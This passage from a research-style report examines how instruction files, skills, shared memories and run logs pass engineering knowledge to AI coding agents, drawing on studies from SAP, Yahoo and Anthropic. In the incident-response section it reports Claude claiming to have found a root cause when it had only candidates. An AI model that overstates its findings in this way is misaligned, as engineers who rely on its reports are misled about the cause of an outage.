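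References to things that no longer exist are better evidence of documentation drift than a count of edits. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Treude and Baltes ran an automatic checker on 356 public repositories and found possible references of this kind in 23.0% of them. Such a checker cannot detect reasons that no longer hold.

Frequent editing does not prevent drift either. Mehtiyev and colleagues found three outdated lines in active projects that had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits of their files. Xu and Wu found that for 24 days in 2026, an AGENTS.md in OpenAI's public Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that someone had deleted. In a separate internal project, OpenAI had an agent for maintaining documents that was meant to catch this sort of mismatch.

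### When two files give different instructions

Teams that use several agents often keep a file for each. Among repositories with an instruction file, Shanto and colleagues found two or more formats in 42.2% of the more popular half and 21.6% of the less popular half. The usual pair was AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

In Dawarich, a popular open-source program for tracking one's location history, AGENTS.md tells agents to check the formatting of JavaScript code with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. By default, Codex loads only the first file and Claude Code only the second, so neither agent would normally encounter the disagreement. Two developers using different agents could end up reformatting each other's code.

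To see how common this is, Shanto and colleagues took 386 pairs of sections on the same subject from different files in the same repository, and two people compared each pair. The sections gave the same guidance in different words in 126 pairs, and different but compatible information in 198. The remaining 62 pairs, or 16.1%, would lead an agent to behave differently depending on which section it read, for example by installing the program with npm or with pnpm. The researchers found that an agent could obey both sections of every pair at the same time.

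The 16.1% is an upper estimate of the errors, because only 48.2% of all pairs applied to the same part of the repository. A rule for the web interface may properly differ from one for the database. Real conflicts are still easy to create, given how people write these files. Where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md appear together, they cover almost the same topics (a median overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their headings have little in common (0.27), so a developer who updates "Running tests" in one file may not find "Test commands" in the other.

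The simplest solution is to keep one text. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 344 references from CLAUDE.md files to other files, and 301 of them pointed to AGENTS.md. Many teams evidently treat AGENTS.md as the authoritative copy of their instructions.

### What agents do with a stale line

An outdated instruction file does little harm if agents distrust it. Xu and Wu tested whether agents do. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, a file might require print statements for status messages where the code used a logging system. They then had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each project.

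The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. In one reply it said the existing code went against CLAUDE.md, although the file was out of date. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

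Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI companies train their models to rank instructions above tool output so that an attacker cannot take over an agent by hiding commands in a web page. As a result, the model gives an outdated sentence in the file priority over the code it once described.

They also found that adding a sentence to the user's personal file, telling the agent to follow the existing code in such cases and to report each inconsistency, raised the share of choices that matched the code to 91.4%. But in every one of their projects, the file was the outdated source. If someone had mistakenly cut the timeout in the code to 60 seconds while the note still gave 230, the same sentence would tell the agent to keep the mistake. Reporting is the more useful part of the instruction because a person can then decide which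 source is right. Both agents reported the inconsistencies in all 160 runs with the sentence.

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied a different kind of stale line, which names a file or folder that has moved. They used the three real cases above: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs altogether.

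The agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the outdated location, because no task required it. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the stale line hardly affected the result. However, the test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, and the way the agents shortened its output also hid the error signal. In 19 of 40 runs, the stronger model's first check of its repair ran no tests. It usually tried again and succeeded, which added about two steps per run, though that estimate is exploratory.

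In 732 runs, the agents never corrected the file or suggested fixing the line. They went down the wrong path 133 times and told the user about it in 21 final reports. Nobody had asked them to maintain the documentation. An engineer who hits the same obstacle every week will eventually fix it out of irritation, but each new agent session encounters it for the first time.

Deleting the stale line did not always work as well as correcting it. With no test command, the stronger model needed as many steps as with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In both experiments the agent could discover the problem by looking at the repository, but that would not reveal that a note about a hardware fault was outdated.

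### Can an agent write the file itself?

If people neglect these files, a company might let an agent write them. Claude Code already has a command that examines a project and drafts a CLAUDE.md. Anthropic advises users to add what Claude would not discover on its own, which includes most of the knowledge discussed here.

Shanto and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini could reproduce the files developers had written. They gave it a short summary of each repository, a checklist of topics and three example files from other projects, then compared 278 parts of the generated files with the developers' versions. The generated text fully preserved the developers' intent in 19.4% of cases, partly preserved it in 61.2% and omitted it in 19.4%. The partial matches usually kept the general idea but lost particular requirements or conditions.

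GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far behind the models that companies now use. It also worked from a summary rather than the code, so the 19.4% is weak evidence of what a current agent could do with a whole repository. The type of error is more informative than the rate. The model wrote a section on ownership and contacts for 97% of the files, although little in its inputs indicated whom to contact. A better model with access to the code would recover many of the lost details, but it could recover the history behind the 230 seconds only if somebody had recorded it.

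### The case for skills

In *Knowledge Activation*, Gal Bakal of Yahoo argues that agents do well on open-source software partly because their training data is full of it. Inside a company, an agent guesses, an engineer corrects it, and the agent then runs into another unwritten rule. Senior engineers bear most of this burden, which Bakal calls the "institutional knowledge tax". New employees impose it too, but more slowly.

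Bakal argues that the usual approach of letting an agent search the company's documents falls short, because a search returns passages to read and the agent must still work out which tools to use, what it has permission to do and what comes next. A skill can specify all of this. In Bakal's design, each skill covers a single coherent action and has seven parts: its purpose, the steps, the tools, information such as who owns it, the restrictions that apply, links to the skills that might follow, and validators, which are scripts that check whether the result meets the company's standards. Validators are the most promising part for the problem of ageing, since people are more likely to notice a failing script than an outdated sentence.

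A company would produce these skills in three stages. It would first collect knowledge from experts, runbooks and incident reports, then compress it, and finally deliver each piece to an agent at the moment of need. The aim of the compression is high "knowledge density", which Bakal defines as

ρ(k, τ) = v(k, τ) / c(k)

where v is the value of a piece of text k for a task τ, and c is the number of tokens it uses.

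This measure is sensible for procedures but could lead people to cut reasons. On an ordinary day, the explanation of the 230-second limit uses tokens and adds nothing, because the agent only needs to leave the setting alone. The explanation becomes useful when the hardware changes. A company that judged density by everyday tasks would cut the explanation and keep the rule. None of the seven parts is specifically for the history of a decision, although an author could put some of it under the purpose.

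Yahoo has tried the approach with 87 skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, and their experience of the work had improved on all four of the survey's measures. This is the most direct evidence from inside a company, and it suggests that the skills are useful, but it consists of engineers' own estimates in a study by one of Yahoo's employees. It doesn't show how much of the senior engineers' knowledge the skills contain, or whether the effects on agents' results match the engineers' impressions. A later section covers those effects.

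### What workers keep back

The first stage of Bakal's process depends on experts' willingness to hand over what they know. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this willingness in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, with 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. None took part as software engineers, so the results apply to engineers only by analogy.

Each participant handled a simulated problem from their own field, such as an employee's confidential complaint about a manager. They explained their reasoning and discussed the case with two simulated coworkers. A model then extracted the knowledge from this material and drafted a skill, which the participant could correct. Finally, the researchers asked 30 people whether they would let their organization reuse the material in an AI system, and asked 31 whether they would let other professionals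 in it reuse the material.

Nearly everyone in one group (96.8%) agreed to reuse by people, with one refusal, while 76.7% of the other group agreed to reuse by AI, with seven refusals. If one more person in the AI group had agreed, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The exact size of the gap is unreliable, but participants' explanations make its direction believable.

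Among those who agreed to share with AI, 87% released their finished work and the same share released their written reasoning, but only 65% released their conversations. People sharing with other professionals held back conversations about as often, so this reluctance has little to do with AI. Participants said that conversations contained private feelings and feedback about colleagues, and that a reader could easily take what was said out of context.

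Engineers' discussions of a failed training run are usually less personal than a complaint about a manager, but they include who made the mistake and what people wrongly suspected. An engineer who shares only her tidy final procedure leaves both out.

The reasons that did concern AI were mostly about control and jobs. Participants in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 3.1 in the other group) and more control over how others would interpret that expertise (4.7 against 3.9). Five of them mentioned that they might be replaced, compared with one in the other group. Several doubted that an AI could handle cases that depend on emotion or nuance. These fears resemble those of the employees in Anthropic's interviews who would not say how much time AI saved them.

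Participants said they would share more readily with AI if they could later correct, restrict or withdraw their contribution, and if they were credited when someone used it. One wanted to be notified at each use so they could correct anything out of date. This would help keep skills current as well as being fairer to contributors, because the person who knows why a rule exists is often best placed to notice that it no longer applies. Credit would also help later engineers, who could see from the name on a skill whom to ask about it. However, some participants would share only anonymously, so colleagues with questions about those participants' skills would not know whom to ask.

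## Agent memories and run logs: what the agents record themselves

An expert can choose what to put into a skill, but the software around an agent automatically keeps a log of each run. Some of the logged material later becomes agent memory.

Suppose an agent at the invented lab spends a night on a stalled training job. It first replaces the machine named in the error message, which doesn't help. Then it restarts the job with a shorter timeout, and the job fails sooner. Toward morning it finds that the network freezes for about three minutes and recovers by itself. All of this is in the log, but another agent that runs into the same problem six months later may see very little of it.

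### From a night's work to a stored note

| Step | What happens | What can go missing | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Software saves commands, outputs and messages | Events outside the session, such as a repair in the machine room | A person who was there |
| Selection | The agent picks out what seems worth keeping | Anything it never opened | A person who reads the log |
| Summary | The agent writes a short note | Wrong turns, doubts and conditions | The engineer, if the software asks her |
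| Storage | Software saves the note for later sessions | The link back to the log | Scans for passwords and duplicates |
| Retrieval | A later agent searches the notes | Notes whose wording doesn't match the new problem | Tests of the later agent's work |
| Revision | An agent rewrites, merges or deletes notes | Details that looked unimportant that day | Comparison with the previous version |

The log is the fullest of these records and the hardest to read. *L4* (2025) analyzed reports of 428 failures in the training of large language models on one platform, where a diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average. The logs for a single failure averaged 16.92 gigabytes. At about four characters per token, that is about four billion tokens, thousands of times the capacity of a million-token context window. Logs alone were enough to diagnose 53.9% of the failures. Another 36.0% also required monitoring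 data from the machines, and in the remaining 10.1% the logs held no useful clue.

An agent therefore has to search a log, and its notes cannot include what the search leaves out. *APEX-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks in which the agent must use logs to find a fault. Poor handling of the logs accounted for 38% of the signs of failure. In one task, the model DeepSeek V3.2 ran a single unfiltered search and got back 16,515 characters with a warning that the output was incomplete. It changed the code despite the warning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the same task by refining its search several times. Newer models probably search better, but a note based on a careless search can be worded as confidently as one based on a careful search.

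Software may also discard material before the agent makes any choice. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes two methods that remove material. In context editing, fixed rules delete parts of the context to keep it within its limit. In programmatic tool calling, the agent writes code that processes its tools' outputs and returns only the final result. If that result shows only that the job recovered, the agent may never see how long the freeze lasted.

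### SAP's shared memory

The business software company SAP has put most of this cycle into daily use. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system that selected teams there use to pass lessons from one engineer's coding agent to another's. Companies like SAP write some of their software in internal languages that may not appear in any model's training data, so an agent has to learn them from the code and from earlier work.

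Other systems let agents share lessons, but the agent has to decide to record one, and it may not do so while it is busy with a task. SAP's system starts the process automatically. Each project has a few text files where the agent records what it learns. When the agent finishes a task, a hook runs a script that compares these files with a saved copy. If something has changed, the script collects the new lines, along with up to five lines on either side and the nearest headings, and gets the engineer's approval before sending them.

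The engineer can stop a bad note this way, but she can't approve a note the agent never wrote. If the agent writes only "keep the timeout at 230 seconds", the failed attempt with a shorter limit is recorded only in the log. Her approval also just allows the note to be transferred, and the system doesn't prompt anyone responsible for the cluster to check whether it is true.

The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turns the approved lines into questions and answers, with a working example and caveats where the source has them. The lab's note might become the question "Why do jobs on the west cluster die when I lower the timeout?", followed by an answer about the freezes. Storing questions helps with a weakness of skills, which is that whoever writes a skill's one-sentence description has to anticipate how a problem will look. An engineer or agent in trouble usually has a question, and SAP's search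 weights a match with the stored question at 0.7 and a match with the answer at 0.3.

The model is instructed not to add claims that the captured text doesn't support. But Dhanyamraju and Raghav point out that the model did not solve the original problem, did not see every constraint and cannot test whether the advice will work elsewhere.

Next, an automatic gate looks for passwords, personal data, unsafe code and similar risks. It can pass a memory, rewrite it or drop it, but it cannot hold a doubtful one for a person to review. The developers tested the gate on 56 invented cases, three times each. In 135 of the 168 runs it did what they expected, in 32 it was more cautious than necessary but kept the memory, and in one it blocked a harmless memory. It never let an unsafe one through. The developers wrote both the cases and the acceptable answers, and they did not separately test whether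 the gate catches false statements. An incorrect explanation of the freezes might pass because it would contain no password or dangerous code.

By 22 July 2026 the system had processed 900 contributions. Of these, 483 produced a total of 1,144 memories, an average of 2.37 each, and the other 417 produced none. Developers looked at some of the 417 and found that almost all of them repeated what the store already contained. If the rest are similar, little was lost. But SAP cannot yet tell which stage dropped a given contribution, and the working system discards the gate's reasons after acting on them.

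Repetition can be useful evidence too. If five teams separately report the same three-minute freeze, the lab has better grounds for believing in it than if one team does. SAP gives each memory a trust score from 0 to 10, but the score doesn't count independent reports. It gives two points for a working example, one for caveats, up to one for being recent, up to four for agents' votes and up to two for people's votes. For each group of voters, the system multiplies the maximum by

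B = (vR + mC) ÷ (v + m)

where v is the number of votes and R is the share of them that are positive. C is a starting value of 0.5, and m, which sets how strongly that value counts, is 10 for agents and 3 for people.

A new memory with an example and caveats starts at 7.0. Three positive votes from agents and one from a person raise it only to 7.71, so a few enthusiastic or malicious voters cannot push it to the top. But the formula also keeps the scores of wrong memories high. If ten agents all vote against a wrong memory, B for agents falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the score drops by only one point. It drops by one more point over two years because of age. If the lab replaced its network hardware and nobody voted, the note about 230 seconds would still score 6.0 two years later.

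Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that a memory that is wrong but not suspicious can circulate until enough users vote it down. Voting is an extra step after the work is done, and agents need instructions to do it. Nobody has yet checked the score against success on real tasks. SAP was also still evaluating whether agents find the right memories and write better code with them. The operating figures therefore show that a company can collect many such notes, but not yet that the notes help.

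### Rules with owners and memories with names

Another group at SAP wants people to have more control. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* concerns agents that handle work such as purchasing and invoices, and proposes a store made of "process atoms". Each atom contains one rule, a reference to the document it came from, the situations it applies to and the reason for it. For the invented cluster, an atom might look like this:

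```
Name:           Keep the 230-second timeout
Source:         Incident report on the west cluster freezes
Applicability:  Training jobs on the west cluster
Action:         Leave the communication timeout at 230 seconds
Purpose:        Let jobs survive network freezes of about
                three minutes
```

The purpose field is an improvement on SAP's coding memories, which have no such field, though the answer can include a reason. The source field is just as valuable, because an engineer can go back to the incident report and see what people suspected at the time. However, having a purpose field can lead a model to fill it in even when the source gives no purpose, and auditors face the separate problem of working out whether a recorded reason is the real one.

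Under the proposal, a department would own the rules in its field and approve changes to them. In the paper's example, a company accepts differences of up to €250 between an invoice and an order. If it lowers the limit to €100, its purchasing experts change one atom, and every agent that uses the rule gets the new figure. When two documents give different limits, the system should detect the conflict and a person should settle it. The proposal is much closer to a system of record than SAP's coding memory is, but it needs far more human time. Dhanyamraju and Raghav consider human review hard to scale in a large organization, and Anthropic's study suggests that attention is already the scarce resource. The researchers have built only a proof of concept for a purchasing scenario.

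Sundaresan's Hivemind would leave each employee's memory with the employee. In one example, Alice is working on a login problem that Bob solved three months earlier. Her agent queries Bob's agent, which returns his reasoning under his name without interrupting him, so Alice knows whom to ask if the answer makes no sense. SAP's coding system stores contributors under pseudonyms and hides even those from the agents that use the memories. This protects contributors from surveillance, but it also removes the information about whom to ask, which instruction files mostly lack too.

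Sundaresan suspects that a central store discourages contributions because everyone can see and search them. The studies cited for this idea disagree. One found that employees shared less when supervisors monitored them closely, but another found more sharing where monitoring was meant to help employees develop. The participants in Song and colleagues' experiment wanted to be able to correct or withdraw what they contributed, so they would probably prefer Hivemind's arrangement.

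The federated design has its own drawbacks. Without a central index, it is harder to find out who knows something, and teams that use different names for the same thing may miss each other's notes. If Bob's computer is off, nobody can reach the memory stored on it.

Both kinds of store hold only what Sundaresan calls "tacit-knowledge residues", the traces that surface when someone works with an AI. Moving the store or giving a supplier control of it changes who can find the residues but does not add to them. Bob's agent can return his reasoning about the login problem because he once typed it, but it would have nothing on the many problems he solved without an AI.

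### What repeated rewriting does

A memory that agents use every day needs regular revision, and the simplest way is to have a model rewrite the whole text after each task. Suppose each rewrite keeps 95% of the details, and each detail survives or disappears independently of the others. The expected share left after n rewrites is then 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% after 20. Small changes in the share kept each time have a large effect, since after 20 rewrites about 82% of the details would remain at 99% and only 12% at 90%.

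*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more sudden loss. The researchers used an earlier method in which the model rewrites its notes at each step, and tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent scored 66.7% on the tasks. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% scored by an agent without any notes. The researchers call this context collapse.

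The collapse breaks the assumption of independence because more than 99% of the text disappeared at once. A program that compares the length of each version with the last would detect this immediately, but a steady loss of 5% is harder to see. That loss is also unlikely to affect all details equally, because little in an ordinary day's work would lead a model to keep a sentence about a fault that appears twice a year when it shortens its notes. The figures for the collapse come from one case study and don't show how often it happens.

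Zhang and colleagues describe a related tendency, brevity bias, in which repeated optimization makes instructions short and generic. In their example, from an earlier study of software that writes tests, the optimization produced advice like "create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is reasonable but too general to teach an engineer anything.

Their remedy is to keep the notes as a list of separate entries instead of rewriting the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. One component works on the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or changed entries. Ordinary code merges these into the list, so the model can't shorten the rest. A further step removes duplicate entries. On average, the method beat strong alternatives by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial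 ones.

This should prevent both the collapse and the slow erosion of entries that nobody touches. A team could still lose the note on the freezes if it used the counts to decide what to delete, because a note that agents need twice a year will have a low count even if it saves a training run each time.

Work in 2026 found the opposite fault. According to *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the notes in Zhang and colleagues' method can swell to 80,000 tokens after five passes through 200 training examples. The comparison used FiNER, a test in which a model labels figures in financial documents:

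| Method | Length of notes (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | about 1,500 | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 79,000 | 70% |
| Meta Context Engineering, short | about 1,500 | 73% |
| Meta Context Engineering, long | 20,000 | 75% |

More text helped both methods, but choosing the text well helped more. Zhang and colleagues had argued that models, unlike people, do better with long and detailed notes because they can pick out what matters themselves. These results are evidence against the strong form of that argument. They are weaker evidence about engineers' knowledge, because the labeling test's questions are similar enough that a short text can cover most of them. A training cluster has many rare faults, and a team cannot tell in advance which one it will need to know about.

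A single set of notes can also contain rules that help with one kind of task and harm another. The 230-second timeout, for example, saves jobs on the invented cluster, but at Meta a longer limit almost never helps. *RIZZ* (2026) therefore keeps separate notes for each branch of work, for families of tasks and for everything together, and moves a rule to a wider level only when evidence from several branches supports it. SAP's store instead uses tags and caveats to show where a rule applies, which works as long as the original note included that condition.

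The most useful idea for an organization may be to make summaries reversible. *ACE* (2026), a different method from Zhang and colleagues' despite the shared initials, adjusts how much of its earlier work an agent sees at each step of a single task, and can bring back material it left out before. A lab could do the same over years by keeping the raw logs and linking each note to the log behind it. Then, if someone doubted the explanation of the freezes, an agent could read the original record instead of the twentieth version of a summary. Storing seventeen gigabytes per failure is cheap, although that is a lot to read.

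### A logbook that people kept

Engineers kept logs of long training runs before agents could do it for them. The best-known public example is Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it released in May 2022. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company published the full day-to-day logbook so that other researchers could build on the work. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, the logbook has 114 pages and documents how on-call engineers kept the training going. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and the job was running for only 52% to 59% of that time.

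Many entries are short and practical. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, gives examples in which an engineer requeues run 12.52a after a machine failure, asks for machine 68 to be replaced, or records a failure at around step 1,950. An agent's log would contain the same facts, probably with more precise times. Other entries record the pressures behind the team's choices: "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged." That entry helps a later reader understand why the engineers restarted a job before they understood its failure.

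The logbook also openly records mistakes, including other people's. According to one entry, the cloud provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to replenish the spare machines. A reader quoted this entry in a Hacker News discussion where another, nharada, called the logbook the "true secret sauce" of training. A third noted that Meta's engineers had used no special software and had added each new entry to the top of a document.

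The team's failed attempts matter most to anyone who wants to repeat the work. The engineers abandoned full-scale run 11 and started a new series as run 12. A bug in the code that splits the model across GPUs had wasted some of the earlier experiments. In runs 12.35 to 12.40 the team replaced its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, with a simpler one, and later called this a bad idea. It also lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, from 0.00009 to 0.00004 in several steps, raised it to 0.00006 and then cut it to 0.00003. An engineer who found only the last number in a script would not know the reason for it, just like one who finds 230 seconds without an explanation.

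*Infrastructure and platforms for training* notes that the team also had automatic records of its measurements, but that these could not explain why someone had changed a setting or stopped a run early. The record people kept also had gaps. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. Without complete software logs, the team had to estimate the automatic restarts from the number of machines it had replaced.

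Engineers who write for colleagues can also admit that they don't understand something. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes the training of a later open model, whose error suddenly jumped and did not return to its earlier level. "I dunno why," the writer says, and then lists what the team tried, including another optimizer "which looked great until it didn't". The next team with this problem learns which fixes failed and that the cause is still unknown.

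Agents can record failures and doubts too. In *VERSE* (2026), an agent that was improving the software around other agents summarized its first round at the top of its code. It wrote that the accepted changes had fixed three tasks but broken two that used to work. It also noted that four of nine changes in task results had not recurred on a second try, and concluded that a single run was about as informative as a coin toss.

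But the same summary overcounts the shell commands. The agent reported about 110 per session, most of them spent on exploration. The round had been interrupted and restarted, and the agent had added together the two attempts in the log, each with 53 to 62 commands. The course notes warn of this mistake, since a tracking program may miscount a training run that spans several restarts. An engineer on call that night would have remembered the restart, but the agent had only the log. It built its next tool partly because of the wrong count.

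Agents' raw logs keep failed attempts at least as well as people's logbooks do, and agents can write down their doubts. These failures and doubts are more likely to disappear when software turns the logs into shared memory. SAP's format requires a direct answer, and its model outputs nothing when it finds no reusable knowledge. "I dunno why" doesn't answer a question, so the pipeline would probably drop it, or keep the attempted fixes without the admission that nobody understood the problem.

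*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people read some of the logs themselves. A team would start with its 20 most recent failed runs, read each from the first request to the end, and identify the earliest failure that changed the outcome. It would also read runs that seemed to succeed but skipped their checks. Software may suggest causes, but a named person would have to sign any conclusion that affects repairs or accountability. If a log lacks the information needed to answer a question, the team would change what it records so that the next reader can find the answer.

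## Whether written knowledge lets an agent do what the engineer could

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Anthropic reliability engineer Alex Palcuie described using Claude to help repair the service that runs Claude. Since about January 2026, Palcuie has turned to Claude before checking the monitoring dashboards when something fails. Palcuie answered the title's question with a no, reasoning that Anthropic would not be hiring more reliability engineers if Claude could do the job. But the talk includes one case in which written knowledge was enough for Claude to outdo an experienced engineer, and another in which it was not.

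### Errors on New Year's Eve

On 31 December 2025, requests to the model Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude had two files to work from. One was a skill in which Palcuie had described how a request travels from edge servers, through servers that check quotas and decide whether to admit it, to the machines that run the model. The other, shared across the company, explained where the data warehouse is, which tables matter most and how to find out more about them.

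Claude queried the last hour of errors and traced them to an exception in the image-processing code. That code had been running for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests, and all had started that evening. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, created at about nine a minute. The other 3,800 had not yet sent any requests. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a bug to the API team and would not have called in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve.

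Palcuie described the files as covering the system and its data, not fraud. Claude used them to find its way around the system, but it decided what to investigate and wrote the database queries itself. Palcuie had written down mostly relational knowledge in Collins's sense, such as which tables in the data warehouse matter most. However, Palcuie didn't run the same investigation without the files, and Claude might have found the tables by itself, more slowly.

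A newcomer can benefit too. When servers began to crash on another occasion, a teammate who had joined two or three months earlier and had not yet trained for on-call work pointed Claude at the logs. Claude found the file and line of the failing check before Palcuie had read two pages of the logs.

### A lost cache that looked like a surge in demand

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much the token affects later ones, and the value holds the information they take from it. These numbers don't change, so the servers keep them in memory, in a **key-value cache**. Without the cache, a server would process the whole text again for each new token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens instead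 of 1,000.

With a cache, the server works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. It then adds tokens one by one. Prefill needs a lot of computing power, and the cache is large and easy to break. If the servers lose it, they have to repeat the prefill for many prompts they had already processed. On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. The servers are doing far more work, although users may be asking for no more than before.

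Each time Palcuie showed Claude a graph like this, Claude concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. It should have investigated how the cache was lost and whether any of it could be saved. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding the correction to CLAUDE.md solved the problem for lost caches, but according to Palcuie, Claude still mistook correlation for causation in many other situations.

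Similar mistakes appear elsewhere in the talk. Palcuie's colleagues keep a record of the main changes across the company, and Claude can quickly list those that coincided with an incident. But it tends to report that it has found the root cause when it has only three candidates. Palcuie finds about 80% of an incident report drafted by Claude readable and convincing, but considers Claude poor at identifying causes, partly because it lacks background such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. The team now has Claude mark each doubtful passage as a task for a person, and treats the report as unfinished until someone has dealt with every task.

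The correction in CLAUDE.md linked one graph pattern to one cause. Palcuie's suspicion is broader and comes from having seen this outage "too many times in the past year". This is Naur's problem of recognizing a resemblance that no rule captures. A general line such as "consider other causes before blaming demand" wouldn't tell Claude which other cause to consider.

A less pessimistic explanation is that the note recorded a conclusion when it should have recorded a test. An engineer could tell the agent to compare the number of prompts users send with the number the servers process in prefill. If only the second has risen, the servers are repeating work. That instruction would catch a lost cache and other faults that make servers repeat work, including some Palcuie has never seen. The talk doesn't show whether anyone tried this.

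### Coding tasks with and without a file

Controlled experiments can show what an agent would have done without its file. The largest, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), tested four pairs of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent had to fix a bug or add a feature in a real Python project, and it succeeded if its code passed hidden tests.

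The researchers used two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects, none of which had an instruction file, so the agents generated one with their standard command. The researchers built the other set, CTXBENCH, from 138 tasks in 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already written a file. They ran these tasks with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' own. The table gives the percentage of CTXBENCH tasks that each model solved.

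| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the average success rate by about 2 percentage points here and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. The gap of about 4 points between developers' files and generated ones is significant (p = 0.038), so developers' files do seem more useful than what an agent extracts from the project. The weakest model gained the most from developers' files and the strongest lost a little. This would fit with better models needing less help, but each figure in the table has a standard error of about 4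 points.

The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents ran more tests, searched more files and took two to four more steps per task because they followed the files' instructions. For example, they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many files also include a project overview, but agents with an overview were no quicker to reach the code that needed changing.

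*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller study with newer models, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. It used 17 tasks from three Python projects and 288 runs. The agents had either no context file, the developers' whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of topic pages to consult when they chose. Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs under these conditions, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study could easily have missed a real effect, so these similar pass rates don't establish that the files make no difference. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks.

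Khatri then examined runs that had failed by only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one task, an agent had to make a program renew its login token before the token expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classes this as a poor choice of pattern. But the project's maintainers presumably had a reason to want early renewal, and an agent that knew the reason might have chosen differently. Khatri tested the conclusion by giving agents the real AGENTS.md on two such tasks, and the file never turned a failure into a success. The file therefore didn't supply what the agents needed, which could have been either skill or knowledge of an unwritten preference.

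The clearest benefit in Khatri's study came from a single warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the topic pages. It also finished about a quarter faster with either the file or the topic pages, but the success rate did not reflect the benefit. This part of the analysis is exploratory and covers only five tasks, but the warning is the kind of thing an engineer learns by losing time to slow test runs.

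### How reliably agents follow a rule

An agent can benefit from a rule only if it follows the rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* measured adherence directly, using a rule that only adds a comment to the code. CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with "// @tracked", and a program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6, and some used Opus 4.6 or 4.7.

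Without the file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to none of 524 functions. With a matching 250-line file, it did so for 67.7% of them. The agent did not follow the rule reliably enough for the file to replace a hook.

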